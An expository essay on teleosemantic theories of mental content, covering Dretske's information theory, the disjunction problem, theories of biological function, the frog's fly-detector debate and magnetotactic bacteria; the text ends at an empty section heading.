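# What a neural state means to the organism that has it: teleosemantic accounts of representation

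## Carrying information and having a meaning

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about how a physical state, such as the firing of a nerve cell, comes to mean something. On these theories, meaning depends on biological function, which is very roughly the job for which natural selection or learning kept the state, or kept the systems that make and use it. According to *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, Ruth Millikan and David Papineau published the founding works in the mid-1980s. They aimed to explain how the inner states of a wholly physical creature could be about the world whether or not anyone interprets them.

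In this literature, a representation is a state that stands for something and can therefore be correct or incorrect. Its content, or meaning, is what must be true for it to be correct or, for a desire or a motor command, what must be done. A state misrepresents when it occurs but its content is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) says a full theory must explain both whether a state is a representation and what makes it one, and why it has the content it does rather than some other. Philosophers have worked mostly on content. The two questions are separate, because someone could be sure that a cell's firing is a signal without knowing what it signals.

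### What information leaves out

A state carries information about a condition if its occurrence changes the probability of that condition. Suppose a fly is in front of a fly-eating animal at 1 moment in 10, and a certain cell in the animal fires at 90% of those moments and at 10% of the others. Over 1,000 moments, the cell fires 90 times in the 100 moments with a fly and 90 times in the 900 without one. Half of the 180 firings therefore coincide with a fly, so a firing raises the probability of a fly from 0.1 to 0.5. The cell's silence also carries information, because it lowers the probability to about 0.01.

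The figures give no grounds for calling the 90 firings without a fly false alarms. They record only how often the cell fires with and without a fly present. Suppose drifting specks of dirt caused all 90. Every firing would then coincide with a fly or a speck, so someone reading a meaning off the statistics would have better grounds for "fly or speck" than for "fly". An engineer who had built the cell as a fly alarm could count the firings at specks as errors, but only by appealing to the cell's purpose, which the statistics don't include.

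Fred Dretske, the philosopher who did most to bring information into this debate, used a stricter notion. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), he holds that a signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, is 1. Given the receiver's knowledge alone, the probability must be less than 1, or the signal adds nothing. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel left if, given the reading, there is certain to be some. By this standard, the cell above never carries the information that a fly is present, because the probability is only 0.5.

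Dretske required a signal to make a condition certain because a lower threshold would cause problems. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could make each of two conditions 0.91 probable while their joint probability was only 0.82. It would then carry the information that each holds but not the information that both do. A lower threshold would also violate what Dretske called the xerox principle, which says that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. If each link has a probability of 0.91, the probability of A given C can drop to about 0.83, which is below the threshold. He also saw no principled place to set a lower threshold. Someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls still does not know that it is red.

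An obvious objection is that nothing in nature is certain. The gauge's wiring, for example, might fail. Dretske answered that any talk of information takes some conditions as fixed, such as that the wire is sound, the spring has its usual stiffness, and nobody is tampering with the dial. He called these the channel conditions. Given these conditions, the reading must be correct. He compared this with calling a refrigerator empty without counting the air molecules, and he admitted that what may count as fixed is partly a pragmatic matter. *Probability and information* (1983), a commentary in the same journal, objected that measurement errors persist whatever people do to remove them, and that a sound theory should treat them as irreducible.

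Dretske welcomed the fact that his definition rules out false information. If the probability of a condition is 1, the condition holds, so false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. A gauge that reads half full when the tank is empty does not carry the information that there is fuel in it. But a belief can be false and still have the same content, so content cannot consist only of information in this sense. A state also carries more information than belongs to its content. Whatever carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it is not a circle. In Dretske's own example, a man called Herman announces that he won't come to a party. The remark may carry the information that Herman dislikes the host and that he can speak English, but it means only that he won't come.

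### The disjunction problem

The crude causal theory, which appeals to causes rather than correlations, cannot explain how a state could misrepresent. It holds that a state represents that a cat is present if and only if the presence of a cat is always what causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with Joan, who glimpses a small fox and thinks "cat". Because a fox has caused the thought, cats are not its only cause, so on this theory it cannot mean "cat". The nearest content that fits is "cat or small fox", which makes Joan's thought true, since there is a small fox. Any apparent error changes the content in the same way, and so no longer counts as an error. This is called the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the content.

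*Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (Fodor 1984) states the problem in a general form. (The title refers to the University of Wisconsin, where Dretske and another causal theorist, Stampe, had been developing such views.) Suppose S usually causes a state R, but T occasionally does. We would like to say that R means S and that the T cases are mistakes. Yet R correlates better with "S or T" than with either alone, so a theory that ties content to the best correlation implies that R means "S or T".

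Dretske had tried to block this by giving a special role to learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, correcting mistakes, until some structure in the child's brain responds to the information that a thing is a bird. This training fixes the structure's content. If the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", the structure has occurred without the information it developed to carry, so the child has a false belief. Fodor objected that the learning period has no clear end. That is fair, but Dretske's account can perhaps survive it, since many useful distinctions are vague. Fodor's other objection is more serious. If the child had seen an airplane during the lessons, the child would have said "bird" then too. The training therefore linked the structure to birds or airplanes, not just to birds, and the child's later belief about the airplane is true.

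One could answer that the teacher would have corrected the child. Fodor considered this reply but thought neither he nor Dretske could accept it, because content would then depend on what the teacher intends, and an intention already has content. But an animal's habits can be corrected without anyone intending it, if snapping at flies feeds the animal and snapping at specks doesn't. Teleosemantics builds on a similar idea.

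Later informational theories dropped the demand for certainty and held that a state represents whatever it has the strongest statistical tie to. This allows for occasional mistakes and rules out many silly candidates. The firing of a cell in the eye, for example, raises the probability that the shops are open, but it is tied far more closely to other things. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that the approach still fails when mistakes are common. Their example is a predator that avoids both honeybees and droneflies, which are harmless insects that look like honeybees. Suppose that either insect triggers the predator's inner state 60% of the time, and that 40% of the insects it meets are bees and 60% are droneflies. The probability that an insect is a bee and triggers the state is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while for a dronefly it is 0.6 ×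 0.6 = 0.36, so when the state occurs, a dronefly is the more likely cause. But a predator whose state meant "dronefly" would have no reason to avoid a harmless meal. Its behaviour makes sense only if the state means "bee" or "dangerous animal". And if content did follow the statistics, killing some bees could change what the predator's state means.

A defender might say that the state means "bee-looking thing", which is true of both insects. Artiga and Sebastián grant that this is somewhat plausible for a simple predator, but it is not at all plausible for people, who can clearly think about bees even where most of what they call bees are droneflies.

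The engineer's purpose seems to be missing. Fodor compared a thermometer with a coin in his pocket. The column in the thermometer varies with air temperature, and if there is a fault in the tube, the reading is wrong. The coin's diameter also varies with air temperature, as well as with the temperature of his body, but nobody would say that it represents one of these and misrepresents it when the other interferes. A thermometer, unlike the coin, has a purpose. But it has that purpose because people made it with an intention, which brings back the trouble with the teacher, so a theory of content needs purposes that don't depend on anyone's intentions.

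### Selected function

Hearts pump blood and make a beating sound. Pumping kept the ancestors of present-day animals alive and so helped pass on the genes for hearts, while the sound did not. Pumping is therefore the heart's selected function, the effect for which natural selection kept hearts. Karen Neander gave the best-known definition for physiology in 1991. She defined an organ's function as doing whatever organs of its type did that increased the fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused selection of the genes behind it. Later writers added that the selection should be fairly recent, since a penguin's flippers descend from limbs that evolved for flight but are no longer for flying.

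A trait can have a function of this sort without performing it. The pineal gland, a small gland in the brain, still has the function of secreting melatonin even if damage leaves it unable to secrete any. The philosopher Justin Garson explains that this is not a paradox, because a trait's function depends on its history, while its ability to perform that function depends on its present condition. A trait can also fail to perform its function when nothing is broken. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) mentions a diseased heart that cannot pump, but also a mating display that fails to attract a mate.

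Natural selection might have kept cells of this type because, when they fired with a fly in front of the animal, the animal snapped and ate. That history, which lies outside the 1,000 moments, would distinguish the two halves of the 180 firings. Only the 90 firings with a fly are like the ones that explain why the cell exists, so if the cell represents flies at all, the other 90 are misrepresentations. The number of misrepresentations hardly matters. If snapping takes little effort and a fly is a good meal, selection could keep a cell that was wrong nineteen times in twenty. Similarly, what matters for the predator is the bee stings its ancestors avoided, however many droneflies they also passed up. Dretske moved in this direction from 1986 on, taking a state's content to be what it has the function of indicating.

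Fodor, who had some sympathy with this approach, saw a problem with it. If a mechanism has the function of producing R when and only when S is so, then R can be false only when the mechanism malfunctions or the circumstances are abnormal. This seems harmless for a cell that responds to flies, since a windblown speck can count as an abnormal circumstance. It is harder to believe about people, who seem able to reach false conclusions with healthy brains in normal circumstances.

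When philosophers in this field speak of functional "norms", or of what a heart is "supposed" to do, they mean only that a thing with a function can fail to perform it. A norm in this sense is descriptive, much like a statistical norm. Hearts spread because they pumped, but nothing about what anyone ought to do follows from that fact about the past. The "norms" of content are of the same kind. Calling a firing an error compares it with a history and does not imply that the cell has broken an obligation.

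Natural selection is slow, and hardly any animal evolved to recognise doors, so most teleosemanticists let learning confer functions as well. Garson goes furthest, holding that a trait's function is whatever activity caused its kind to reproduce better, or simply to last longer, than its competitors in a population. This gives functions to a connection between neurons that outlives others because of what it does, and to an infant's piercing cry that persists because it brings the father. Critics object that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet no one thinks their hardness has a function. Garson has tried to exclude such cases with further conditions on what counts as a population. Dussault (2026), in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition*, argues that one of these conditions, that the competitors be of a similar type, fails.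 He would count only what he calls selection for service. The dispute is still open, and it matters a good deal for any state that an animal acquired by training.

### The rival idea of function

Many biologists and philosophers use "function" without considering history. The main rival to selected function comes from Robert Cummins's *Functional analysis*, which holds that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. On this view, pigeons' wings have the function of enabling flight because they help to explain how pigeons fly. Cummins argued that their wings would still have this function if flying stopped doing pigeons any good.

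Cummins also denied that functions explain why a part is there. Some single-celled animals have a contractile vacuole, a small sac that pumps out excess water and keeps freshwater species from bursting. Marine species have it too, although they have the opposite problem with water, and the explanation of its presence is almost certainly the same in both. Genes specify the sac whatever it does, and selection only removes some genetic plans; it never rewrites them. Garson claims only that a function partly explains why a trait persists in a population, which is more modest than the claim Cummins attacked. For example, deterring biting flies helps explain why there are striped zebras. Cummins allowed something very similar when he said that selection explains why there are protozoans of the kind that has the sac, so the two sides are closer on this point than their slogans suggest.

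Cummins and Millikan are further apart on malfunction. For Cummins, a part has a function only if it can perform it, so a heart that cannot pump does not have the function of pumping. Millikan objected to this, and added that on his account clouds arguably have the function of making rain, given their place in the water cycle, though clouds have no purpose. Neither objection need be serious for someone who studies how the circulation works, but the first is close to fatal for a theory meant to explain error in terms of unperformed functions.

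Some philosophers want to explain malfunction without appealing to evolutionary history. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, take functions to be regular contributions to an organism's biological goals, such as survival and reproduction. They point to a bacterium with a new mutation that lets it digest a new sugar. The trait is useful at once, but selection has not yet had time to act on it, so on the historical account it has no function. Fabian Hundertmark and colleagues replied with an imaginary pandemic. If pneumonia stops most lungs from supplying oxygen, lungs no longer make a regular contribution, so Dong and Piccinini's account implies that they have lost their function, when in fact they are failing to perform it. Dong and Piccinini answered in *Rethinking Functions* that what counts is what lungs do when they do contribute. They also suggested that a contribution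 is regular enough if natural selection could act on it, but Hundertmark observed that this makes the account depend on selection again. On Millikan's historical account, an exact double of a person that came together by accident would have a heart with no function. Cases like this lead some philosophers to look for theories of content that don't depend on history either.

Neither kind of function is enough to make something a representation. The pineal gland has a function and can fail to perform it, but the melatonin it secretes is not true or false of anything. Most teleosemantic theories therefore look for a producer, the system that makes a state, and a consumer, the system that responds to it. When one vervet monkey gives a leopard alarm and another runs up a tree, the caller is the producer and the listener is the consumer. The essay *Teleosemantics* identifies the call's content with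 the circumstance that would make the listener's response appropriate. Inside a single animal, the producer might be part of the visual system and the consumer the muscles and circuits that catch prey. Consumer-based theories such as Millikan's take the content to be the condition that explains how the consumer's response succeeded in the past. Causal-informational theories such as Neander's take it to be the feature that selection shaped the producer to respond to, so the two kinds of theory can assign different contents to a cell that fires at flies.

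## The frog's fly detector

Philosophers take the fly-detecting cell they argue about from an experiment on the leopard frog, *Rana pipiens*. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded the firing of single fibres in the optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain. Physiologists had mostly assumed that the eye sends the brain a kind of copy of the light falling on it, and they had tested the eye with small spots of light. Lettvin and colleagues suspected that the fibres respond to patterns that matter to a frog, so they planned to show frogs things to eat and things to flee from, as well as spots and geometrical figures.

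Frogs hunt by sight and are easy to fool. "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" (1959) reports that a frog will leap at anything the size of an insect or a worm if it moves like one, and will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move.

### The 1959 recordings

The experimenters opened a small flap of bone behind the frog's eye, or over its brain, and inserted a fine metal electrode. The frog lay on a cork platform under a moist cloth, a position in which frogs keep still. In front of its eye stood an aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across, grey on the inside. The experimenters used a large magnet on the outside to move small objects, each with a magnet attached, over the inner surface. The paper gives sizes in degrees of visual angle, and one degree on this hemisphere was slightly less than an eighth of an inch.

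The fibres fell into four main kinds. Contrast detectors fire as long as a sharp edge is in view, moving or still. Convexity detectors fire at small dark objects and at corners. Moving-edge detectors fire at any edge while it moves, and dimming detectors fire when the light dims. Each kind responds in much the same way in bright light as in light about 300 times dimmer.

The convexity detectors (in full, "net convexity detectors") made the paper famous. They fired when an object of 3° or less passed through the part of the visual field they covered, and stopped when it left. If the object came in and stayed, they went on firing for a long time, though a tenth of a second of darkness ended the response for good. Straight edges had no effect. In a fibre that covered about 7°, a dark square 8° on each side produced no response when it moved in edge first, but a good one when it moved in corner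 first. Jerky movement worked better than smooth movement, and objects lighter than their background produced almost no response.

One test used a large colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view. The fibre did not respond when the experimenters waved the photograph in front of the eye. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object, 1° across, over the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together. The small dark object therefore has to move against its background to excite the fibre.

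Lettvin and colleagues wrote that they had been tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", and they asked whether one could better describe "a system for detecting an accessible bug". They usually named a fibre after the quality that excites it most, which gives "convexity detector". The name "bug perceiver" also depends on what a frog needs to find. Much of the later philosophical debate is about whether the meaning of a fibre's activity is fixed by what excites the fibre most or by what the frog needs to find.

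The recordings could not settle that, because the frogs were lying still. They showed what makes the fibres fire, but not how a hunting frog uses the firing. The paper also gives a reason to think that the path from fibre to tongue is indirect. The fibres end in the optic tectum, a part of the frog's brain that handles vision, and none of the cells deeper in the tectum responded like any of the four kinds of fibre.

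Later research has shown that the frog's prey-catching is less simple than it once seemed. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, reports from Neander's work that several kinds of visual cue trigger a real frog's strike, and that the frog catches prey in different ways depending on distance and angle. Experiments on toads have drawn attention to cells in the tectum. The thalamus, another part of the brain, also matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even its own limbs. Miller (2021), in *The Intervening Touch of Mentality*, describes the field as moving from simple reflexes to more complex views of instinct. Even so, according to Bergman, the frog can get used to a stimulus to some extent but cannot otherwise learn new ways to tell prey from other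 things, or new things to do with a fly.

### Four candidate meanings

Philosophers usually discuss an idealised frog with one inner state, called the signal. A small, dark, moving thing causes the signal, which makes the tongue shoot out. Three descriptions of the signal's content are common: that there is a fly, frog food, or a small, dark, moving thing. Millikan's consumer-based theory gives "frog food", and Neander's causal-informational theory gives "small, dark, moving".

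A fourth candidate for the signal's content is the instruction "catch this here". The frog can carry out an instruction or fail to, but the instruction itself is neither true nor false. Millikan holds that some simple signals are both descriptions and instructions, so the frog's signal could have this content as well as one of the others.

The candidates differ in what they count as a mistake. In the table, the pellet and the worm are small, dark and moving.

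| Stimulus | What the frog does | "Fly" | "Frog food" | "Small dark moving thing" | "Catch this here" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live fly, moving | Snaps | Correct | Correct | Correct | Succeeds if the frog catches it |
| Lead pellet | Snaps | Error | Error | Correct | Succeeds if the frog catches it |
| Edible worm | Snaps | Error | Correct | Correct | Succeeds if the frog catches it |
| Fly that has never moved | Nothing | No signal; a fly missed | No signal; food missed | No signal; nothing missed | No instruction |
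| Large hand, healthy frog | Does not snap | No error | No error | No error | No instruction |
| Large hand, frog with damaged thalamus | Snaps | Error | Error | Error | Fails, as the hand is too big |

The pellet matters most because responding to it is a mistake on the first two candidates but not on the other two. On the third candidate, a frog that fills its stomach with lead has been right every time, which sounds odd. But if the signal means "fly" or "frog food", a healthy frog misrepresents the world whenever a pellet goes by, even though its eyes and brain are working exactly as they evolved to work. Neander finds this hard to accept of so simple an animal. The third candidate still allows for error, as in the case of the hand, but only when the frog has something wrong with it or is in some other abnormal situation.

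A frog that fails to detect a motionless fly is not misrepresenting anything unless the absence of the signal is itself a signal meaning "no fly here". A fly that flies in and settles is a different case from one that has been still all along, because the convexity detectors keep firing after it lands. If the frog's signal also continued, a signal meaning "small dark moving thing" would become false as soon as the fly landed, so anyone who favours that content should probably broaden it to include things that have just stopped.

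### Fodor's objection

Suppose that where frogs evolved, the flies and the small dark moving things were all the same objects. A frog that snapped at flies would then have snapped at the same times, and eaten the same things, as a frog that snapped at small dark moving things. Fodor concluded in 1990 that selection for catching flies would in that case also be selection for catching small dark moving things, so a history of selection cannot make the frog's neural signal mean "fly" rather than "small dark moving thing". Allen's *A Tale of Two Froggies* retells a version in which the choice is between "food" and "food or pellet". Where there are no pellets, both contents would lead to snapping in the same circumstances.

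Millikan answers the pellet version well by requiring a content to help explain why the ancestors' snapping succeeded. No ancestor gained anything from a pellet, so pellets have no place in that explanation. Some wider category, such as "fly or flying pig", will always fit the past equally well, but any generalisation from past cases faces the same difficulty. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, thinks it unfair to expect a theory of content to solve it.

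Allen adds that food and the things that set off the signal never matched perfectly. Frogs snap at so many things that some inedible ones must have flown past their ancestors long before there were pellets. The real choice is between "nutritious and signal-causing" and just "signal-causing", and frogs that caught more nutritious signal-causing things would have done better than frogs that merely caught more signal-causing things.

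A more general reply applies even where two properties always go together. The philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy that sorts balls by size. Only the smallest balls fall through to the bottom, and they all happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, since colour has no effect on what falls through. In the same way, one could ask which property of flies mattered to selection in the frog's past, but more than one did. Flies set off the signal because they were small, dark and moving, and they were worth catching because they were nutritious. Sober's distinction rules out properties that had no effect, but it leaves both of these.

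### A chain of effects

The remaining problem differs from Fodor's, although the two often share a name, and it would arise even if half of all specks were dirt. In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) describes the history of an idealised frog in eight steps. A speck crosses the frog's field of vision and casts an image on its retina. The nervous system produces the signal, which makes the frog turn its head and shoot out its tongue. The tongue meets the speck, and the frog swallows it. The speck is an insect, and the frog digests it and is more likely to live and breed. All eight steps help explain why frogs still have the mechanism. As Neander put it, the frog detects small dark moving things to detect flies, and it detects flies to find food.

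The heart has a similar chain of functions. It contracts to pump blood and pumps blood to supply oxygen, but nobody needs to pick one of these as its only function. For the signal, however, each choice of function gives a different column of the table.

The amount of benefit also can't settle whether the frog's signal represents flies or small dark moving things. Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, proves this for an imaginary creature that eats peaches, and the reasoning carries over to frogs. Suppose that the signal occurs at all and only small dark moving things. Out of 100 such things, 80 are flies, each of which adds 10 units of fitness, and 20 are bits of dirt, each of which subtracts 1. If the mechanism is a fly detector, it has 80 hits that add 800 units and 20 false alarms that lose 20, for a total of 780. If it is a detector of small dark moving things, it has 100 hits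 that add an average of 7.8 units and no false alarms, which also totals 780. The second description counts the 20 snaps at dirt as hits, but it doesn't change what any frog ate, so the total, on which selection depends, stays the same.

The two sides in the debate prioritize different things. If the signal means "small dark moving thing", it is true as often as possible, 100 times in 100 rather than 80, while if it means "fly", a true signal is worth more, 10 units rather than 7.8. But there is no obvious reason to stop at "fly", since a signal that meant "uninfected fly with no crow standing nearby" would be worth even more when true. There is also the separate problem of why the signal should be about anything outside the frog at all, since the pattern of light on the retina precedes it as reliably as the speck does.

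### Making one content out of several

One response is to combine the candidate contents, so that the signal represents something like "small, dark, moving food". Nicholas Agar's *What Do Frogs Really Believe?* (1993) is the usual reference for this idea. The combined content handles the cases in the table surprisingly well. Responding to the pellet is an error, because the pellet is not food, but responding to the worm is not. A frog that ignores a motionless fly has missed nothing, because the fly is not moving. The combined content reflects both what the frog can detect and what it gets out of detecting it.

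Artiga objects that if every property that helped is part of the content, the frog must also represent its prey as unpoisoned and fitness-enhancing, which no scientist would say. The theory would then avoid assigning many contents only by assigning a single absurd one. The objection is strong against a content that combines every helpful property, but weaker against one that combines only a few, provided that there is a principled reason to stop there. Withrington (2024), in *Frogs recognize prey*, offers such a reason. The content must both explain the benefit and be among the causes of the signal. A fly's lack of poison presumably does not help to cause the signal, but one might think that its food value does not either. "Prey" passes the test only if being an animal of a certain kind counts as a cause of the size and movement that the eye detects.

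Martínez also builds one content out of several, but by looking at the world rather than the frog. On one well-known theory, a natural kind is a cluster of properties that keep occurring together because some mechanism holds them together. Martínez starts with a property the animal can detect and one it can use, then looks for the mechanism that has kept them together in the animal's surroundings, choosing the most specialised if there are several. The content is the whole cluster that this mechanism maintains. For the imaginary peach-eater, the detectable property is being orange and round, the useful one is being nutritious, the mechanism is the reproduction of peaches, and the content is "peach". By the same steps, a frog that ate only flies would have a signal that means "fly".

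Artiga raises two difficulties. The pattern of light on the retina also occurs regularly with flies, and the account does not clearly exclude it from the cluster. Animals also seem to represent some things, such as redness, that may not be clusters. A third difficulty is that frogs also eat worms, which do not come from flies, so fly reproduction cannot explain why small dark moving things in general are so often edible. The mechanism that does explain it might be as broad as animal life, in which case the content would be equally broad.

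Artiga also relies on relations among the candidates, but appeals to explanation instead of clusters. He first follows Millikan in listing the properties that explain how the responding system succeeded in the past, which rules out light patterns because they don't feed the frog. He then picks the property that best explains why the others on the list occur together. His main example is the dragonfly, which has neurons that fire only when a target about 1 or 2° in size moves in a particular direction. Their activity steers the dragonfly so well that it catches about 95% of its prey. If it ate only mosquitoes, the list might include being a mosquito, being small, having wings and being nutritious. Being a mosquito explains the other properties, while being small doesn't explain having wings or being nutritious, so the neurons would represent mosquitoes.

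Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. Being an aphid explains being small and nutritious just as well as being a mosquito does, and neither explains the other. The method therefore gives a less tidy content, "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper" and so on, which Artiga regards as close enough to "bug". For a frog that eats many kinds of insect, the content would come close to the phrase Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to use in 1959.

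Artiga's proposal is the most careful of these, and it gives a reason for ruling out both "black dot" and "nutritious thing". The content it assigns is still a disjunction ("this or that"), though one limited to things that actually fed the animal's ancestors. "Bug" only roughly translates that disjunction, since Artiga rejected "bug" in the mosquito case on the ground that many bugs have no wings. It is also unclear whether the method excludes everything it should. Being a fly explains why a thing has wings but not why a particular fly is free of disease, and freedom from disease also contributed to the frog's success.

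### Accepting more than one answer

Daniel Dennett thought the search for a single content was a mistake. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), he imagined zookeepers who save an endangered species of frog by launching food pellets past them in a zoo without flies. The frogs thrive, and eventually whole generations have never seen a fly. By then it is natural to say that the signal is about pellets, but there was no moment when its meaning changed. Dennett argued that selection can give an old mechanism a new function only if things other than its original target can trigger it. Anyone who believes that meanings evolved should therefore expect some of them to be indeterminate, and does not need there to be a fact about what the frog's signal really represents.

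Bergman has defended this attitude in the most detail. Bergman first separates the frog's case from a much worse kind of indeterminacy, in which any future use of a signal would fit its past use, so that the signal would have no meaning at all. The frog's signal has only a limited range of possible meanings, from features the frog can detect to conditions that benefit it, and "helicopter" is not among them. In the 2021 paper Bergman compared this with vague words such as "bald", which are usable despite their unclear boundaries. If a sentence of our language could mean either "there is a fly over there" or "there is a small dark moving thing over there", a talking frog that heard it could still plan its next meal. By 2024 Bergman had concluded that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon, but the example of the talking frog does not depend on the comparison.

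On this view the signal has several contents, each with its own standard of correctness. A snap at a pellet is right in one respect and wrong in another, while the damaged frog's snap at a hand is wrong in every respect. So error is still possible, but it comes in degrees. Bergman acknowledges that this is a problem, because truth does not normally come in degrees, but suggests that a simple signal could be correct or incorrect without being, strictly speaking, true or false.

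Bergman's positive argument starts from the disagreement over what the frog's signal represents. Philosophers want content to make sense of what the frog does, which favours "food", and to match what the frog can tell apart, which favours "small, dark, moving". No one has found a neutral way to weigh these demands, and Bergman thinks the best explanation is that both contents are real. This inference seems a little hasty, since people also disagree about questions that have one answer. Science might provide a neutral test. *How Frogs See the World* proposes to judge theories by whether their contents fit the best scientific explanations of animal behaviour, and argues that "frog food" fails because that content leaves out smallness, darkness and movement and brings in food. Allen doubts that frogs are a good test case, since scientists don't dispute how to translate a frog's signals and have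 no particular use for a translation. If Allen is right, Bergman's position has very few drawbacks in the frog's case.

Artiga warns that if the frog's state lacks a definite content, many states in the human brain might turn out to lack one too, which would fit badly with cognitive science. And a person who believes that there is a fly in the soup does not believe something halfway between that and "there is a dark speck in the soup".

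Bergman replies that beliefs can have more causes and effects than the frog's signal does. A frog that could learn might swallow a few pellets, dislike them, and come to ignore any speck that follows the pop of an air gun. If its signal meant "small dark moving thing", the frog would now be failing to signal something that was there, so learning would have made it worse at representing the world. It seems better to say that the signal meant "fly" or "food" all along and that the frog has become better at recognising it. Similarly, a state that can guide many actions is not tied to what any one of them needs to succeed. Bergman admits that the argument about learning is not conclusive, because learning might instead have changed the signal's content from one set of triggers to another.

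## The bacterium that follows a magnet

Dretske had already tied meaning to learning in 1986, by thinking about magnetotactic bacteria. These bacteria live in water and mud, and each one contains tiny crystals of a magnetic iron mineral, usually in a chain. Biologists call the crystals and their surrounding membranes magnetosomes. The chain works like a compass needle. The Earth's magnetic field turns it and the whole cell with it, and the cell then swims along the field by rotating thin filaments called flagella. According to *Magneto-Chemotaxis in Sediment*, this reduces a search in three dimensions to a search along a line.

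The field line slopes everywhere except near the magnetic equator, so a cell can follow it down to deeper water and mud. These usually contain less oxygen, which harms the bacteria at high levels. In the Northern Hemisphere, a cell that swims towards magnetic north goes down, and most cells there do swim north. In the Southern Hemisphere most swim south, as Weigel and Pfeiffer (2026) point out in *Directional matching of swimming polarity provides a competitive advantage during bacterial magneto-aerotaxis*. Near the magnetic equator, the two types are about equally common.

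Dretske wrote about marine bacteria that follow magnetic fields. If someone holds a bar magnet near them, pointing against the Earth's field, they swim up instead of down, into water that can kill them. He was looking for an error that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, which he called "nature's way of making a mistake", and this seemed to be one.

### The function to indicate

In the theory Dretske was testing, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Indicating is his earlier notion of carrying information with one change. The earlier definition mentioned what the receiver already knows, and because knowledge has content, that definition couldn't explain content. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, the revised definition leaves out knowledge but still requires certainty under the channel conditions. A state still can't indicate something that isn't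 so, but it can fail to indicate what it has the function of indicating, and then it misrepresents.

In the waters where the bacteria evolved, the magnetosomes pointed towards less oxygen, and cells that swam that way survived. It seems natural to say that the magnetosomes have the function of indicating where there is less oxygen. The bar magnet makes them point towards more oxygen, so they misrepresent.

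The difficulty is that the magnetosomes pointed to where there was less oxygen by lining up with the local magnetic field, which was the Earth's and led down there. So if selection favoured them for indicating the oxygen, it also favoured them for indicating local magnetic north. And if their function is to indicate local magnetic north, the bar magnet causes no error. It changes the direction of local magnetic north, and the magnetosomes still point there correctly, even though the cell dies.

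An intermediate answer is that the magnetosomes indicate the Earth's magnetic north. On this reading, the bar magnet causes an error, but moving the bacterium across the equator doesn't. A north-seeking cell moved from a European lake to an Australian one would swim up into oxygenated water while its magnetosomes correctly indicated the Earth's magnetic north. Dretske concluded that the bacteria did not provide a clear case of error.

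Philosophers now call this the distal content problem. The problem is to explain why a state represents something out in the world (the distal condition) rather than a nearer cause through which the creature detects it (the proximal condition). It also arises for a person who sees a chair across the room. The visual system evolved to respond to objects such as chairs by responding to light, so if a bacterium registers only local magnetism, the same reasoning implies that the person's state represents only a pattern of light. But people walk over to chairs and sit on them, which would make little sense if light were all they represented.

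In *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness*, De Sá Pereira (2023) recalls Dretske's comparison with a simple speedometer. The instrument registers how fast the axle turns, and it gives the right speed only if someone has calibrated it for the size of the tyres. Dretske held that it still represents the car's speed, and that the axle is only the means. That is surely right, because the speedometer's makers meant it to show speed. The bacterium had no makers, so the comparison doesn't show which link in its chain of causes matters.

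### More detectors, and learning

Suppose the bacterium also had a light sensor, and dim light put it into the same inner state as the magnetic field does. The state could then represent lack of oxygen, which the two causes seem to have in common, but Dretske saw that it could also represent "local magnetic north or reduced light". If it does, then when someone holds up the bar magnet, the first half of the disjunction is true, so the whole is true and the bacterium still makes no error. Adding a third sense would not solve the problem, because the disjunction could be extended to include its cause.

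Dretske therefore turned to creatures that can keep learning new cues for the same thing. An animal that flees when it sees a certain predator might learn through conditioning to flee from the predator's smell, and later from the alarm calls of birds. Nothing fixes in advance which cue it could learn next, so any list of the proximal causes of its internal state will be incomplete once it learns another. The predator is the one thing that all the cues, old and new, are signs of, so Dretske argued that the state has the function of indicating the predator.

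Philosophers still disagree about whether Dretske's argument works. At any moment the animal has learned only a finite number of routes, so a critic can say that its state means the disjunction of those, and a longer disjunction each time it learns another. The argument rules this out only if the content stays the same while the animal learns. That is plausible for an animal learning to recognise an old enemy by its smell, but it is what the critic disputes.

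A more damaging objection is that much of perception seems to be innate. If a state can have a definite content only in a creature that can learn new ways of detecting the same thing, then a creature with a fixed set of senses cannot misrepresent anything. A frog, which can't learn new ways to tell prey from other things, would not be misrepresenting a pellet as prey. Some psychologists also think that people have certain basic concepts from birth, and it is hard to believe that nobody could misapply one before learning something. By 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped the general requirement and kept only the narrower claim that the kind of content that explains behaviour must come from learning. This left him with no account of how innate perception can represent objects rather than the light that reaches the retina. Neander later offered an account in which a visual system responds to light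 as a means of responding to objects, and not the other way round.

### What the bacteria can sense

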